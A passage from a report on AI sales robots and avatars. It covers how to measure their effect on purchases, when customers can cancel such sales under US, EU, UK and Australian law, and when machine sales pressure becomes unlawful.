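A trial in a shop doorway needs far more people. In the bedding-store trial, 0.084% of passers-by bought something when there was no robot. For a trial to detect a rise of one fifth, to about 0.101%, d is 0.000168 and the formula gives about 476,000 passers-by per group. At 5,050 passers-by a day, each group would take about 94 days. The shop can't test with and without the robot at the same time, so the whole trial would last about 188 days. Using the average of the two rates in the formula, as Zhou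 and colleagues recommend, raises the number to about 523,000 per group.

When few people buy, detecting a one-fifth rise in the purchase rate takes about 400 sales in the comparison group, whatever the rate is. The bedding shop made 17 sales in its four days without a robot, so it could have detected only a very large change.

A chain can spread the trial over many shops. A hundred shops as busy as that one, half of them with the robot, would see enough passers-by in two days, but the trial should still run for weeks to let the novelty fade. Testing a robot inside the shop also helps, as long as people can't see it before they enter. If 20% of visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 24% takes about 1,700 visitors per group.

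Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than detecting a main effect of the same size. Suppose the cookware chain tests 400 customers in each of its four cells and gets exactly the invented rates. The main effect of the body would be eight points, with a 95% confidence interval of about four to 12. The interaction would also be eight points, but with an interval of about −1 to 17. The chain would have good evidence that the robot sells more than the screen, but not that the body makes the sales talk more powerful. Detecting that interaction with 80% power would take about 975 customers per cell.

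Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. An interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, and the interaction itself is often smaller. If it is half the size, a trial needs 16 times as many people to detect it with the same power (this 16 is unrelated to the one in Lehr's formula). A trial with 80% power for the main effect would have only about 10% power for such an interaction, and statistically significant estimates of it would average more than three times its true size. The same arithmetic applies to differences between older and younger customers. Most shops could reliably detect only big differences between groups, so a trial that finds no significant extra effect on lonely customers is weak evidence that they are safe.

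### Errors and how to recognise them

The easiest mistake is to divide purchases by the number of people who stopped or chatted. The correct denominator is everyone randomly assigned to a version, whether or not they went near the agent. The usual sign of this mistake is that purchases per person who stopped or chatted move one way while total sales stay the same or move the other way, as in the bedding store.

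A sign of novelty is an effect that shrinks from week to week, or one that is much larger for first-time visitors than for returning ones. Song and colleagues think fewer people might stop at the bedding store's robot as it became familiar, while clerks might get better at taking over from it. The later weeks of a test are therefore the best guide to a permanent robot's effect.

Some studies use questionnaires to measure what people say they would do, rather than recording what they buy. In one study in *Never say never* (2026), 27 people rated a physiotherapy agent's messages, and the measure of persuasiveness was whether they agreed that they "would have been convinced by the robot". *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) crossed a human or robot car seller with two levels of autonomy and a discount of about 5% or 85%, but participants only read about the sale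 and did not buy a car. According to the CMA, the evidence on how well hypothetical choices match real ones is mixed. Such studies can help a tester choose between scripts, but estimating extra sales requires data on actual purchases.

Differences in script between groups are harder to spot, because the designer may have meant to change only the face. They show up in the transcripts, where one version talks longer, makes more claims or mentions the price less often. The tester can count words automatically and have people who don't know which version they are reading check a sample for claims. A robot that holds customers' attention will have longer conversations even with identical instructions. That extra talk may be part of the robot's influence, so the tester should report it without trying to remove it.

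Hidden human operators make a robot look more capable than it is. Signs of a hidden operator include results that change with the staff rota and replies that depend on things the software could not have detected. An official should ask a retailer for its operator logs. *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment in which a robot offered people gifts, reports that the operator was the main researcher, that he knew the hypotheses, and that he followed a detailed script after practising in a pilot study. A careful report includes such details so that readers can judge how far the operator's expectations might have affected the robot's behavior. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) reports that the operator's controls also changed how strongly users felt they were dealing with a social being. If people will also steer the robot in normal use, the trial should include them, but its results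 then describe the robot and operator together.

The last error is to randomise days and then analyse customers as if each had been assigned separately. Customers on the same day share the same weather, staff and nearby events, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand independent customers. A tiny p-value from only a few days of data is a sign of this error.

Song and colleagues made this mistake in the bedding-store trial, where they tested more than 62,000 passers-by as independent although each arrangement had only four days. If the four robot days had been chosen at random from eight, there would have been 70 possible choices. Even if every robot day beat every other day, two of those choices (the real one and its mirror image) would give a difference that large, so the p-value could not fall below 2/70, or 0.029. The researchers compared three pairs of arrangements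 and corrected for this, which lowers the threshold to 0.017, so no pair could have passed a test by day. The change was so large that the robot probably did double the share of people who stopped, but four days per arrangement can't support a p-value below 0.001.

Reshuffling the labels this way also solves the problem. The tester works out every assignment the coin tosses could have produced and checks how often the difference would be at least as large as the one observed. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) extends the method to trials where the effect of one block carries over into the next.

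Grouping also increases the number of days needed. The bedding shop made about four sales a day, and chance alone would make that vary by about two. If the underlying rate also varied by about two sales between quiet and busy days, the trial would need twice as many days, though pairing the same weekdays would offset some of that increase. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe an online test that seemed to need one week but needed four once they allowed for repeat visits by the same users.

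### When influence is also harm

An agent can change what people buy without leaving anyone worse off. When Fang and colleagues' chatbot raised sales, returns didn't rise and customer ratings didn't fall. The researchers think the chatbot may have informed customers, persuaded them or both, but their data can't separate the two effects. Customers who buy a pan because they learned from a chatbot that it fits their stove are probably better off.

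Evidence of harm has to come from what happens to the customer after the choice. The most useful outcomes are:

- customers pay more than they would have paid elsewhere for the same product or an equally good one
- the extra sales lead to unusually many returns, cancellations or complaints
- buyers ask for their money back once they learn what the agent was promoting
- buyers replace something that still worked, or have hardly used the product months later
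- buyers miss payments or borrow to cover the purchase

The overall return rate can understate how many of the buyers an agent persuaded later changed their minds, because it includes people who would have bought anyway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers buy a pan when there is no robot and five return it, while 120 of 1,000 buy it when a robot is selling and 12 return it. The return rate rises from 5% to 10%, but the robot produced 20 extra sales and seven extra returns. If the other buyers behaved as before, about a third of the people it persuaded returned the pan.

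A low return rate does not prove that customers are content. Sending back a pan is a nuisance, and people who never find out that a better one cost less have no reason to try. Satisfaction ratings are even weaker evidence. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

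Instead of relying on customers' opinions, a tester can have an independent expert rank the products for each customer's stated needs, without telling the expert which version the customer met. If customers of the persuasive agent buy lower-ranked products than other customers do, or pay more for equally good ones, the agent has harmed them even if they are pleased with their purchase. The gap in price or quality also lets an official estimate the loss per customer, which is more useful than the number of extra sales for deciding how much effort a case deserves.

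## Which sales can the customer cancel

Customers who regret a purchase can sometimes cancel it, but lawmakers wrote most of the conditions with a human visitor in mind.

### Why cancellation rights began on the doorstep

Britain created a cooling-off period for some credit sales in 1964, and Michigan followed a year later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, held hearings in 1971 and adopted a national rule the next year. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) collects the testimony, which shows what the rule's supporters hoped to fix.

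One complaint was that doorstep sellers caught people by surprise. People who walk into a shop have decided to hear a sales pitch, but a doorstep seller chose the customer and the moment, and could pick someone easy to impress. One told a widow with little schooling that an encyclopedia was a "ticket to college" for her children. Many sellers also hid why they had come. In one encyclopedia sales script, the seller first denied being a salesman, then offered the books free in return for a testimonial letter. The price came later, as a yearbook service at nine cents a day for ten years, about $330 in total.

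Another complaint was that sellers would not leave. Shoppers can leave a shop, but one witness said that a customer who walks out of his own back door will find that "the salesman is still in his living room". Witnesses described people who signed because they felt rude asking a guest to leave, or because the seller had taken the trouble to come. Customers at home also had no way to compare prices, and a salesman on commission could make claims that his employer later disowned.

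A few days to cancel the contract would let the sales pressure wear off and give the customer time to compare prices. It would also discourage the hard sell, since a cancelled sale earns the seller nothing. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2012) describes the same benefits in economic terms, as limiting the abuse of market power and helping buyers with product defects they cannot see at first.

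### Whether those reasons hold for a machine

A robot at the door can surprise a resident almost as a human seller can. It also arrives at a time the resident didn't choose, and a company could send it to the addresses where past sales were easiest. A robot's visit can also hide the intent to sell. Aishida's proposed talk on the dangers of old pots could work much like the encyclopedia seller's survey if residents took it for a public safety campaign.

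The effect of politeness is harder to judge. Reeves and Nass found that people were polite to a computer, but customers don't have to worry about wasting a robot's trip. In the shopping experiments by Choi, Ki and Lee, people felt less judged by an AI assistant than by a human one, which should make refusing easier. But a robot does not get tired or embarrassed, and a customer who cannot physically remove it may have trouble ending the visit, while a home robot is there all the time.

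There is less reason to worry that a company will disown a machine's sales claims, because the company chose the machine's instructions and can keep a record of what it told customers. Comparing prices is also easier than it was, since most customers can look up a pot on their phones while the robot is still talking.

None of this applies to an avatar on a website, which a customer can close at any time. EU law gives online buyers a right to withdraw because they cannot see the goods before they buy. That right does not depend on pressure, so it applies whether the page shows an avatar or a plain list of prices. American federal law has no equivalent for online sales, so the robot's status matters much more there.

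### The tests in the legal texts

The US Cooling-Off Rule, in the Federal Trade Commission's *16 CFR Part 429*, covers what it calls a door-to-door sale. The term is broader than it sounds. It includes sales at workplaces, fairgrounds and rented hotel rooms, and it has three conditions:

- The seller or a representative "personally solicits" the sale, even if the buyer invited them.
- The buyer agrees to it somewhere other than the seller's main office, permanent branch or local address.
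- The price is at least $25 at the buyer's home or $130 anywhere else, whether the buyer signs one contract or several.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2015 amendment, *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*, set the higher threshold for sales away from the home.

The rule does not cover sales that follow negotiations at a permanent shop where the goods are on display, or sales made entirely by mail or telephone. It also excludes land, insurance and securities, emergency purchases in which the buyer signs a handwritten waiver, and repair visits the buyer requested. It does cover extras sold during a repair visit, apart from the parts needed for the repair. Dealers with a permanent place of business don't have to offer the right to cancel when they sell vehicles at temporary sites, and neither do people who sell arts or crafts at fairs.

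"Personally" can mean that a human being does the asking, or that the seller asks the buyer face to face rather than by post. The rule defines a seller as a person, partnership, corporation or association but does not define a representative. A retailer would argue that "representative" has always meant a person with authority to act for the company. A customer could answer that a corporation can only solicit through someone or something it sends, and that sending a machine to do a salesman's job creates the same problem for a buyer at home.

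The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011) gives customers the right to withdraw from two kinds of contract. An off-premises contract is mainly one made away from the trader's business premises, in the "simultaneous physical presence" of the trader and the consumer. A distance contract is one made without that presence, under an organised scheme for distance selling, entirely by means such as the telephone or the internet. The two definitions come from separate directives of 1985 and 1997, which the 2011 directive replaced (EU Monitor, *Directive 2011/83*, 2011).

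Under the directive, a trader can be present through "any other person" acting on the trader's behalf. A robot is not a person, which suggests that a robot alone does not make the trader present. But a company cannot be physically present itself, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets these definitions according to their purpose, which is to protect people from surprise and pressure. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

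In most EU sales made in the customer's home, the customer has 14 days to withdraw whether or not the robot counts as the trader's presence. The sale is off-premises if the robot counts and probably a distance contract if it doesn't. A shop sale is neither, and has no withdrawal period.

The directive does not cover contracts concluded through "automatic vending machines or automated commercial premises", and does not define either term. A company whose robot hands over a pot at the door and takes payment on the spot might claim that the robot is a vending machine and the sale is therefore exempt. The argument looks weak for a robot that starts conversations and urges people to buy, because courts read exceptions to consumer rights narrowly. It is much stronger for a kiosk where customers order by scanning a code.

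The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 put the directive into British law and still use its phrase about simultaneous physical presence, its 14-day cancellation period and its exclusion of vending machines. They exempt off-premises sales of £42 or less, and EU countries may exempt those of up to €50. Neither law has such a threshold for distance sales, so a customer who buys a €30 pot at the door may be better off if the robot does not count as the trader's presence.

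In Australia, an agreement is unsolicited if it results from negotiations between a dealer and a consumer, either by telephone or "in each other's presence" away from the supplier's business premises, and the consumer did not invite the dealer to negotiate. The price must also be above A$100 or impossible to work out when the agreement is made. The law defines a dealer as a person, so the same question arises as under the American rule.

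### Five sales by a machine

The table shows how these tests apply when no employee is standing beside the machine.

| Sale | US federal rule | EU and UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in its owner's shop | No right | No right | No right |
| Robot on a mall concourse or at a fair | From $130 at a temporary site, if the robot is a representative | None at a regular stand; probably 14 days at a temporary site | Above A$100, if the robot counts as a dealer |
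| Robot at the front door | From $25, if the robot is a representative | Usually 14 days whatever the robot's status | Above A$100, if the robot counts as a dealer |
| Home robot offering add-ons | Probably no right | 14 days in most cases | Probably no right |
| Avatar on a website | No right | 14 days | No right |

It is settled law that a customer who walks into a shop, talks to a robot and buys a pot has no right to cancel just because they change their mind, although the shop's own returns policy may allow it. In the EU, paying through a code on the robot's screen normally makes no difference, because a contract that the parties negotiate in a shop and conclude online is not a distance contract.

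The rules are harder to apply when the robot is outside the shop. EU law also treats a contract as off-premises if the trader personally addresses someone away from the shop and the sale follows immediately inside it. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a trade fair visitor had a right to withdraw because the trader had approached them in the common area and then concluded the sale at its own stand.

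Suppose a robot does the same on the pavement. It speaks to one passer-by and leads her to the counter, where a clerk sells her a mattress. If the robot counts as the trader's presence, she has 14 days to cancel. Otherwise, she has made an ordinary shop purchase and has no right to cancel. Unlike at the front door, the outcome here depends on the robot's legal status. A robot that only calls out to the whole street probably does not address anyone "personally and individually", so its status would not matter.

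**On a concourse or at a fair.** Under EU law, business premises include a movable stall that the trader uses on a usual basis, but not a public space, such as a shopping mall, that the trader uses only exceptionally. A cookware company that rents the same spot all year has business premises there, but one that brings a robot for a weekend probably does not.

Customers can cancel some purchases made at trade fairs but not others. In 2018 the Court of Justice considered a vacuum cleaner that the company Unimatic had sold from its stand at a Berlin fair. The court held that such a stand is business premises if a reasonably attentive consumer could expect the trader to do business there and to solicit a sale. That depends partly on how the stand looks. If a robot offers cookware beside a till and a price list, the commercial purpose is plain, so the buyer probably has no right to cancel. The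 purpose is less plain if the robot poses for photographs and then produces an order form.

The American rule depends less on what the customer expects. The Federal Trade Commission (1995) said the rule covered firms that temporarily rented hotel rooms or public halls to sell training courses. A weekend site would also count as a temporary location, but a $90 pot sold there would fall below the $130 threshold. The same pot sold in the buyer's kitchen would easily qualify, if the robot is a representative.

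**At the front door.** An American customer's federal right to cancel depends entirely on whether the robot counts as a representative of the seller. If an employee comes along and makes the sales pitch, that condition is met. If an employee speaks through the robot from an office, the exclusion for telephone sales would not help the company, because it applies only when there is no other contact before delivery, and a robot at the door looks like other contact. State laws may give more protection, and the federal rule leaves them in force unless they are directly inconsistent with it.

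In the EU, whether the robot counts as a visiting trader affects only the details of the right to cancel. If it does, the sale is off-premises, and the seller must normally provide the contract information on paper. Member states may also extend the cancellation period to 30 days for sales made during a trader's unsolicited visit to the customer's home. If an off-premises seller delivered goods to the home at the time of the sale and they are too bulky to post back, it must collect them at its own expense.

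When a home robot makes an offer, no salesperson has visited, because the customer owns or rents the machine. If the robot suggests a storytelling package and orders it over the internet, the sale looks like a distance contract under EU law. The customer usually has 14 days to cancel, but can lose that right for digital content by expressly agreeing to an immediate start and acknowledging that this ends the right to cancel. A simple yes to "Shall I start it now?" is not enough.

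Under EU law, a trader who sells by electronic means must also make sure that customers explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay when they order. If the trader does not, the customers are not bound by the order, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A casual "yes" to a robot at home might not meet this requirement, in which case the customer would have no binding order to cancel.

In the US, a home robot's offers probably resemble online sales, which carry no federal right to cancel. The best counterargument is that a technician invited to fix a boiler counts as a door-to-door seller when offering something extra. A robot brought home to tell stories is likewise using access it was given for another purpose when it makes a sale. Even if that argument succeeded, small purchases might have to total $25 before the door-to-door rule applied.

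On a website, a seller's humanlike face does not affect the customer's right to cancel. EU and UK customers have 14 days to cancel, even if they buy from a digital presenter in a livestream, with exceptions for goods such as perishable food and made-to-measure items. The FTC advises consumers that its cooling-off rule does not cover sales made entirely online. Australia's rules do not cover website sales, even those made by an avatar. They do cover telephone calls, so they could apply when a synthetic voice phones a customer, if the software or the business behind it counts as the dealer.

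### Counting the days

Cancellation periods differ in length, in when they start and in which days count. For example, a customer might agree to buy at home on Friday 4 December 2026, in a sale that the law covers.

| Sale | How to count | Last day to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| US | Three business days after the sale: Saturday 5, Monday 7 and Tuesday 8 December | Tuesday 8 December, until midnight |
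| EU, a service | 14 calendar days after the contract | Friday 18 December |
| EU, goods handed over at once | 14 calendar days after receiving them | Friday 18 December |
| EU, goods delivered on 11 December | The 14th day is Christmas Day, so the period runs to the next working day | Monday 28 December |
| Australia | Ten business days from Monday 7 December, leaving out weekends | Friday 18 December |

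The easiest mistake to make with the American rule is to forget that Saturday counts as a business day. Only Sundays and federal holidays are excluded. A customer who doesn't count Saturday will take Wednesday 9 December as the deadline, when the right to cancel has already ended.

In the EU, weekends and holidays count towards the cancellation period, but if the period would end on one, it runs to the next working day. This rule comes from a general 1971 EU regulation on time limits. When Christmas Day is a Friday, a customer whose goods arrive on 11 December therefore gets three extra days.

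To cancel, an American customer must mail or deliver a written notice by midnight on the last day, and the seller must refund the money within ten business days of receiving the notice. If the notice arrives on 8 December, the refund is due by Saturday 19 December. An EU customer can use a standard form or any clear statement, which only has to be sent by the deadline.

In the EU, if a trader fails to explain the right to cancel, the customer gets up to 12 more months to use it. For the service in the table, the extended period would otherwise end on Saturday 18 December 2027, so it would run until Monday 20 December. The American rule does not extend the period, but it makes the failure an unfair and deceptive practice. Some state laws go further, and California's lets the customer cancel until the seller complies.

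A robot may have trouble meeting the U.S. paperwork requirements. eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, the current online text, requires a receipt or contract and two copies of a completed cancellation form. The seller must also tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel. The receipt must be in the language mainly used in the sales talk, so a robot that switches to Spanish for a customer must also provide its documents in Spanish.

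### Whether customers use the right

In 2010, Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer cancellation rights, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Of these, 35% reported that customers never cancelled within three days, another 29% put the rate below 1%, and 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. American shops took back goods worth about 9% of their sales in 2012, though that figure includes returned gifts and fraudulent returns.

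The survey did not include pure door-to-door sellers, because so few were left. The businesses also reported on themselves, and those willing to talk may have treated their customers better than those that refused. But older studies suggest the same thing. In 1981, researchers working for the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something at home, at a sales party or at work. None had used the rule to cancel. In a companion study, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

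Low use of the right to cancel has more than one explanation. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that businesses might be responding to the right by offering better deals, or that the right might be doing no good. The 1981 survey offers some evidence that buyers kept their purchases because they were satisfied, since only 28 were less than very satisfied. But 82% of buyers did not receive their goods until after the three days, so most could not have discovered a bad pan in time. The EU's period for goods avoids this problem by starting on delivery.

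Politeness also kept some dissatisfied buyers from acting after the visit. Of those who explained why they had done nothing, 27%, or only about seven people, had not wanted to offend the salesperson. This is the only reason on the list that a robot seller might remove.

Sovern also suggests psychological reasons for not cancelling. In one experiment, researchers gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap, and about nine in ten kept what they had. People also tend to leave things as they are and to dismiss evidence that they made a poor choice. These habits would discourage cancelling whatever kind of seller made the sale. Having the product at home early may strengthen them, which would offset part of the advantage of the EU's later start to the cancellation period.

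Customers seem more likely to use their right to cancel when the seller also tells them about it aloud. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% reported that nobody had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Another of Sovern's comparisons is less reliable. He reports that 43% of the sellers who mentioned the right to cancel had a cancellation rate of at least 1%, about twice the share among the others. That figure includes 11 sellers who gave answers such as "very few", which he counted as a rate between 1% and 5%. All 11 had mentioned the right. If "very few" meant less than 1%, the share falls to about a third, against 20% of the sellers who did not mention it. The 53% and 27% figures do not depend on how those answers are counted.

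A robot could give the spoken notice of the right to cancel at every sale and keep a recording to prove it. A human seller has a reason to skip the notice. One of Sovern's respondents worried that mentioning the right might "induce a cancellation". A deployer with the same worry could have the robot rush through the notice, but the recording would show that.

Telling customers they can cancel may not be enough on its own. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* summarises experiments at Deakin University in Australia in which customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when the alternative seemed better to them. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to go ahead.

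Having time to cancel also doesn't give customers information they lacked when they bought. Some participants in the book experiment gave up their book once they learned how the chatbot had steered them, but a customer who doesn't learn this within the 14 days has no new reason to cancel. Cancellation rights are therefore a better remedy for rushed sales than for sales in which the steering was hidden.

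### Changes in 2026

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function, in effect a cancel button. *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page by Malta's consumer regulator, the MCCAA, explains that the duty covers all online traders, although it comes from a directive on financial services.

Online stores must offer a withdrawal function that is easy to find and read and is available for the whole withdrawal period, according to *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, a guide from ECC Finland, the Finnish office of the EU's consumer advice network. Customers enter the details of the contract and confirm that they want to withdraw. The trader must then promptly send a confirmation with the content and time of the notice. Customers can still withdraw by older methods, such as email.

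A shop with an avatar on its website must provide the withdrawal button like any other online shop. The duty is harder to apply to a home robot that sells by voice, because a button can't be displayed prominently in speech. The safest course for the robot's deployer is to put the button in the companion app or account page and have the robot direct customers there. The duty does not cover off-premises sales, so a doorstep buyer may have the same 14 days to cancel but no button. It also does not apply in the UK, which stopped following changes to the directive at the end of 2020.

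On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a directive, COM(2026) 1110, that would simplify consumer rules by amending the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive. Alongside it, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which mainly concerns unfair practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission plans to remove Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, a rule on distance contracts for financial services, because a general ban on deceptive design would replace it. The 14-day right to cancel does not come from Article 16e, so removing that article would leave the right in place.

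The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the package. The current withdrawal period and definitions apply until they adopt new ones, which countries would then need time to put into national law. A lawyer planning a robot launch should compare any adopted text with Article 2 of the current directive, which defines off-premises and distance contracts, and Article 9, which sets the withdrawal period.

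In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, lists the Cooling-Off Rule among its current rulemakings without indicating what might change. The agency reviews its rules every ten years, and its questions to the public include how new technology has affected the rules. A review of the Cooling-Off Rule would be an obvious opportunity to settle whether a robot can be a seller's representative.

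## When sales pressure by a machine becomes unlawful

Customers who cancel within the cancellation period do not have to show that the seller did anything wrong. After that period, or if the sale never had one, a complaint about pressure has to be about the seller's conduct. Neither American nor EU law has a rule written for pushy shop robots, so an official would rely on general bans on unfair selling and bring the case against whoever deployed the robot.

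These bans apply to sales methods, so how much an agent influences customers does not determine whether its method is lawful. In the book experiment, the chatbot that promoted openly changed many people's choices, but it probably broke no rule on pressure.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is illegal.

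The FTC explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The agency has to show three things:

- A claim, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller targets a group such as children or older people, the test looks at reasonable members of that group.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

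The agency does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. A robot's false statement about price or stock easily meets the test, but a display of emotion is a harder case. A retailer would argue that no reasonable adult believes a robot is hurt when a customer declines to buy a pan. That argument is weaker if the robot sells to children, because the standard is then what a reasonable child would believe.

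Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, small losses to many people can count as substantial, but emotional distress ordinarily does not. Suppose a robot makes a shopper feel guilty and he buys a $90 pan he does not need. The FTC would have trouble showing substantial injury, because he lost only $90 minus whatever the pan is worth to him. It would also have trouble showing that he could not reasonably avoid the loss, because he could have walked out.

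The same statement gives an example of a sales technique that qualifies: a seller takes a home appliance apart to inspect it and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. A home robot could do something similar if it stopped reading bedtime stories that a family had already paid for until a parent bought the next package, because the family would lose those stories even if they refused to buy.

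Section 5 alone gives the FTC limited ways to recover money. The agency generally cannot fine a first offender, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that it could not obtain refunds through its main power to seek court injunctions. In subscription cases, the FTC can use a narrower statute with stronger remedies.

### What the FTC had to prove against Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over its paid Prime membership. Besides section 5, the agency relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online sales where charges continue until the customer cancels. Under ROSCA, the seller must disclose the main terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A seller that breaks any one of these duties can be penalized.

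Most of the FTC's evidence was Amazon's screens and internal documents. According to the complaint, joining took a click or two, while cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem, and one internal message described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". The FTC used documents like these to argue that the difficulty was deliberate.

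Days before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the first duty by taking billing details before it disclosed the terms. Amazon settled soon after the trial opened. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, to offer a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. It did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the cancellation process was unlawful.

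The refund terms offer a practical way to identify people who did not want what they bought. Amazon automatically paid customers who had joined through one of the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. If a home robot had sold story packages, an official could similarly count the households that never played the stories.

ROSCA probably applies when a home robot orders a subscription over the internet, but not when a shop robot sells one pan. A broader FTC rule from 2024, known as "click to cancel", would have extended similar duties to subscriptions sold by phone or in person. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required early analysis of the rule's economic effects. In December 2025 the agency invited comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking. Without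 the 2024 rule, a customer who signs up for a monthly tea delivery through a robot at a shop counter depends mainly on section 5 and state law.

### Misleading and aggressive selling in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers selling online and in shops. It gives an authority four ways to find sales pressure unlawful, which differ mainly in how much the authority has to show about customers.

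| Route | What the seller did | Effect on customers the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist (Annex I) | Used one of the listed practices | None |
| Misleading practice (Articles 6 and 7) | Gave false or deceptive information, or left out information that customers need | Likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made |
| Aggressive practice (Articles 8 and 9) | Used harassment, coercion or undue influence | Likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice significantly, and so lead to such a decision |
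| General clause (Article 5) | Fell short of professional diligence | Likely to distort the average consumer's economic behavior materially |

A sales robot could breach several entries on the blacklist. Traders may not create the impression that customers can't leave until they have made a contract, or tell them explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale. They also may not make materially inaccurate claims about the danger to a family if it doesn't buy. A robot that toured European housing blocks giving a talk on the dangers of old pots would breach that last ban if it exaggerated the danger. The authority would need an expert on cookware to prove the breach, but it wouldn't have to show that any resident believed the robot.

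The other routes depend on a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made, which is close to what this report calls persuasive leverage. A trial comparing a pushy script with a neutral one is therefore relevant evidence, but it is not required. Under the directive's recitals, the average consumer is a matter for the court's judgment, not a statistical test. A court could find pressure likely to work without such a trial, or find that a measured effect of three points is weak evidence about the average consumer.

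The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both ideas broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that entering a shop is itself a decision of the relevant kind. A robot's false promise on the pavement can therefore be unlawful if it is likely to bring people into the shop, even if they buy nothing. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. A consumer authority can therefore argue that people find it awkward to refuse a friendly machine, but it must still show that this applies to the robot in question.

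An authority that alleges undue influence must identify the seller's power over the consumer, but it need not show physical force. A shop assistant ordinarily has little power over someone browsing for pans, and there is no obvious reason a robot would have more. The case is stronger for a companion robot in the home, particularly if an older person depends on it for reminders or company.

The Court's decision in *Orange Polska* (2019) shows where ordinary sales pressure ends. Customers of the Polish telephone company ordered a contract online or by phone, then had to decide whether to sign it while the courier who brought it was there. The Polish consumer authority considered this aggressive in itself, but the Court disagreed, at least where customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It said the authority would need to show further conduct that put pressure on them.

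It gave examples of such conduct, such as a courier warning that a delay in signing would mean worse terms later, or mentioning that the customer's refusal could earn him a bad evaluation from his employer. The second example matters for humanlike agents because it involves no threat to the customer and works entirely through sympathy. A retailer could also easily write that line for a robot.

Britain has kept similar tests in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act lets the CMA fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

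### The AI Act's threshold of significant harm

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To use the main ban against a sales agent, an authority has to establish each link in a chain:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
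3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness. The ban applies even without a manipulative technique, though the threshold of harm is the same.

The last requirement, significant harm, will defeat most complaints about shopping. If a robot tricks a customer into buying a €90 pan, the customer loses at most €90. If it persuaded a pensioner in debt to buy a €6,000 kitchen on credit, the harm would be much easier to call significant. The act also counts harm to groups and, according to its recitals, harm that accumulates over time, so an authority could argue that small losses to a very large number of customers are significant in total.

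According to Goodwin's *Background* (2025), a law firm's overview of the EU's digital rules, chatbots and customer-service assistants have minimal obligations under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. A sales agent on an ordinary website fits this description. Consumer law is more useful there, because the directive's general tests require a distorted decision but not significant harm.

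### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its blacklist, and add a chapter on "digital fairness". *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Commission justifies the addition on the grounds that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contained manipulative tactics, which cost EU consumers an estimated €10.3 billion a year.

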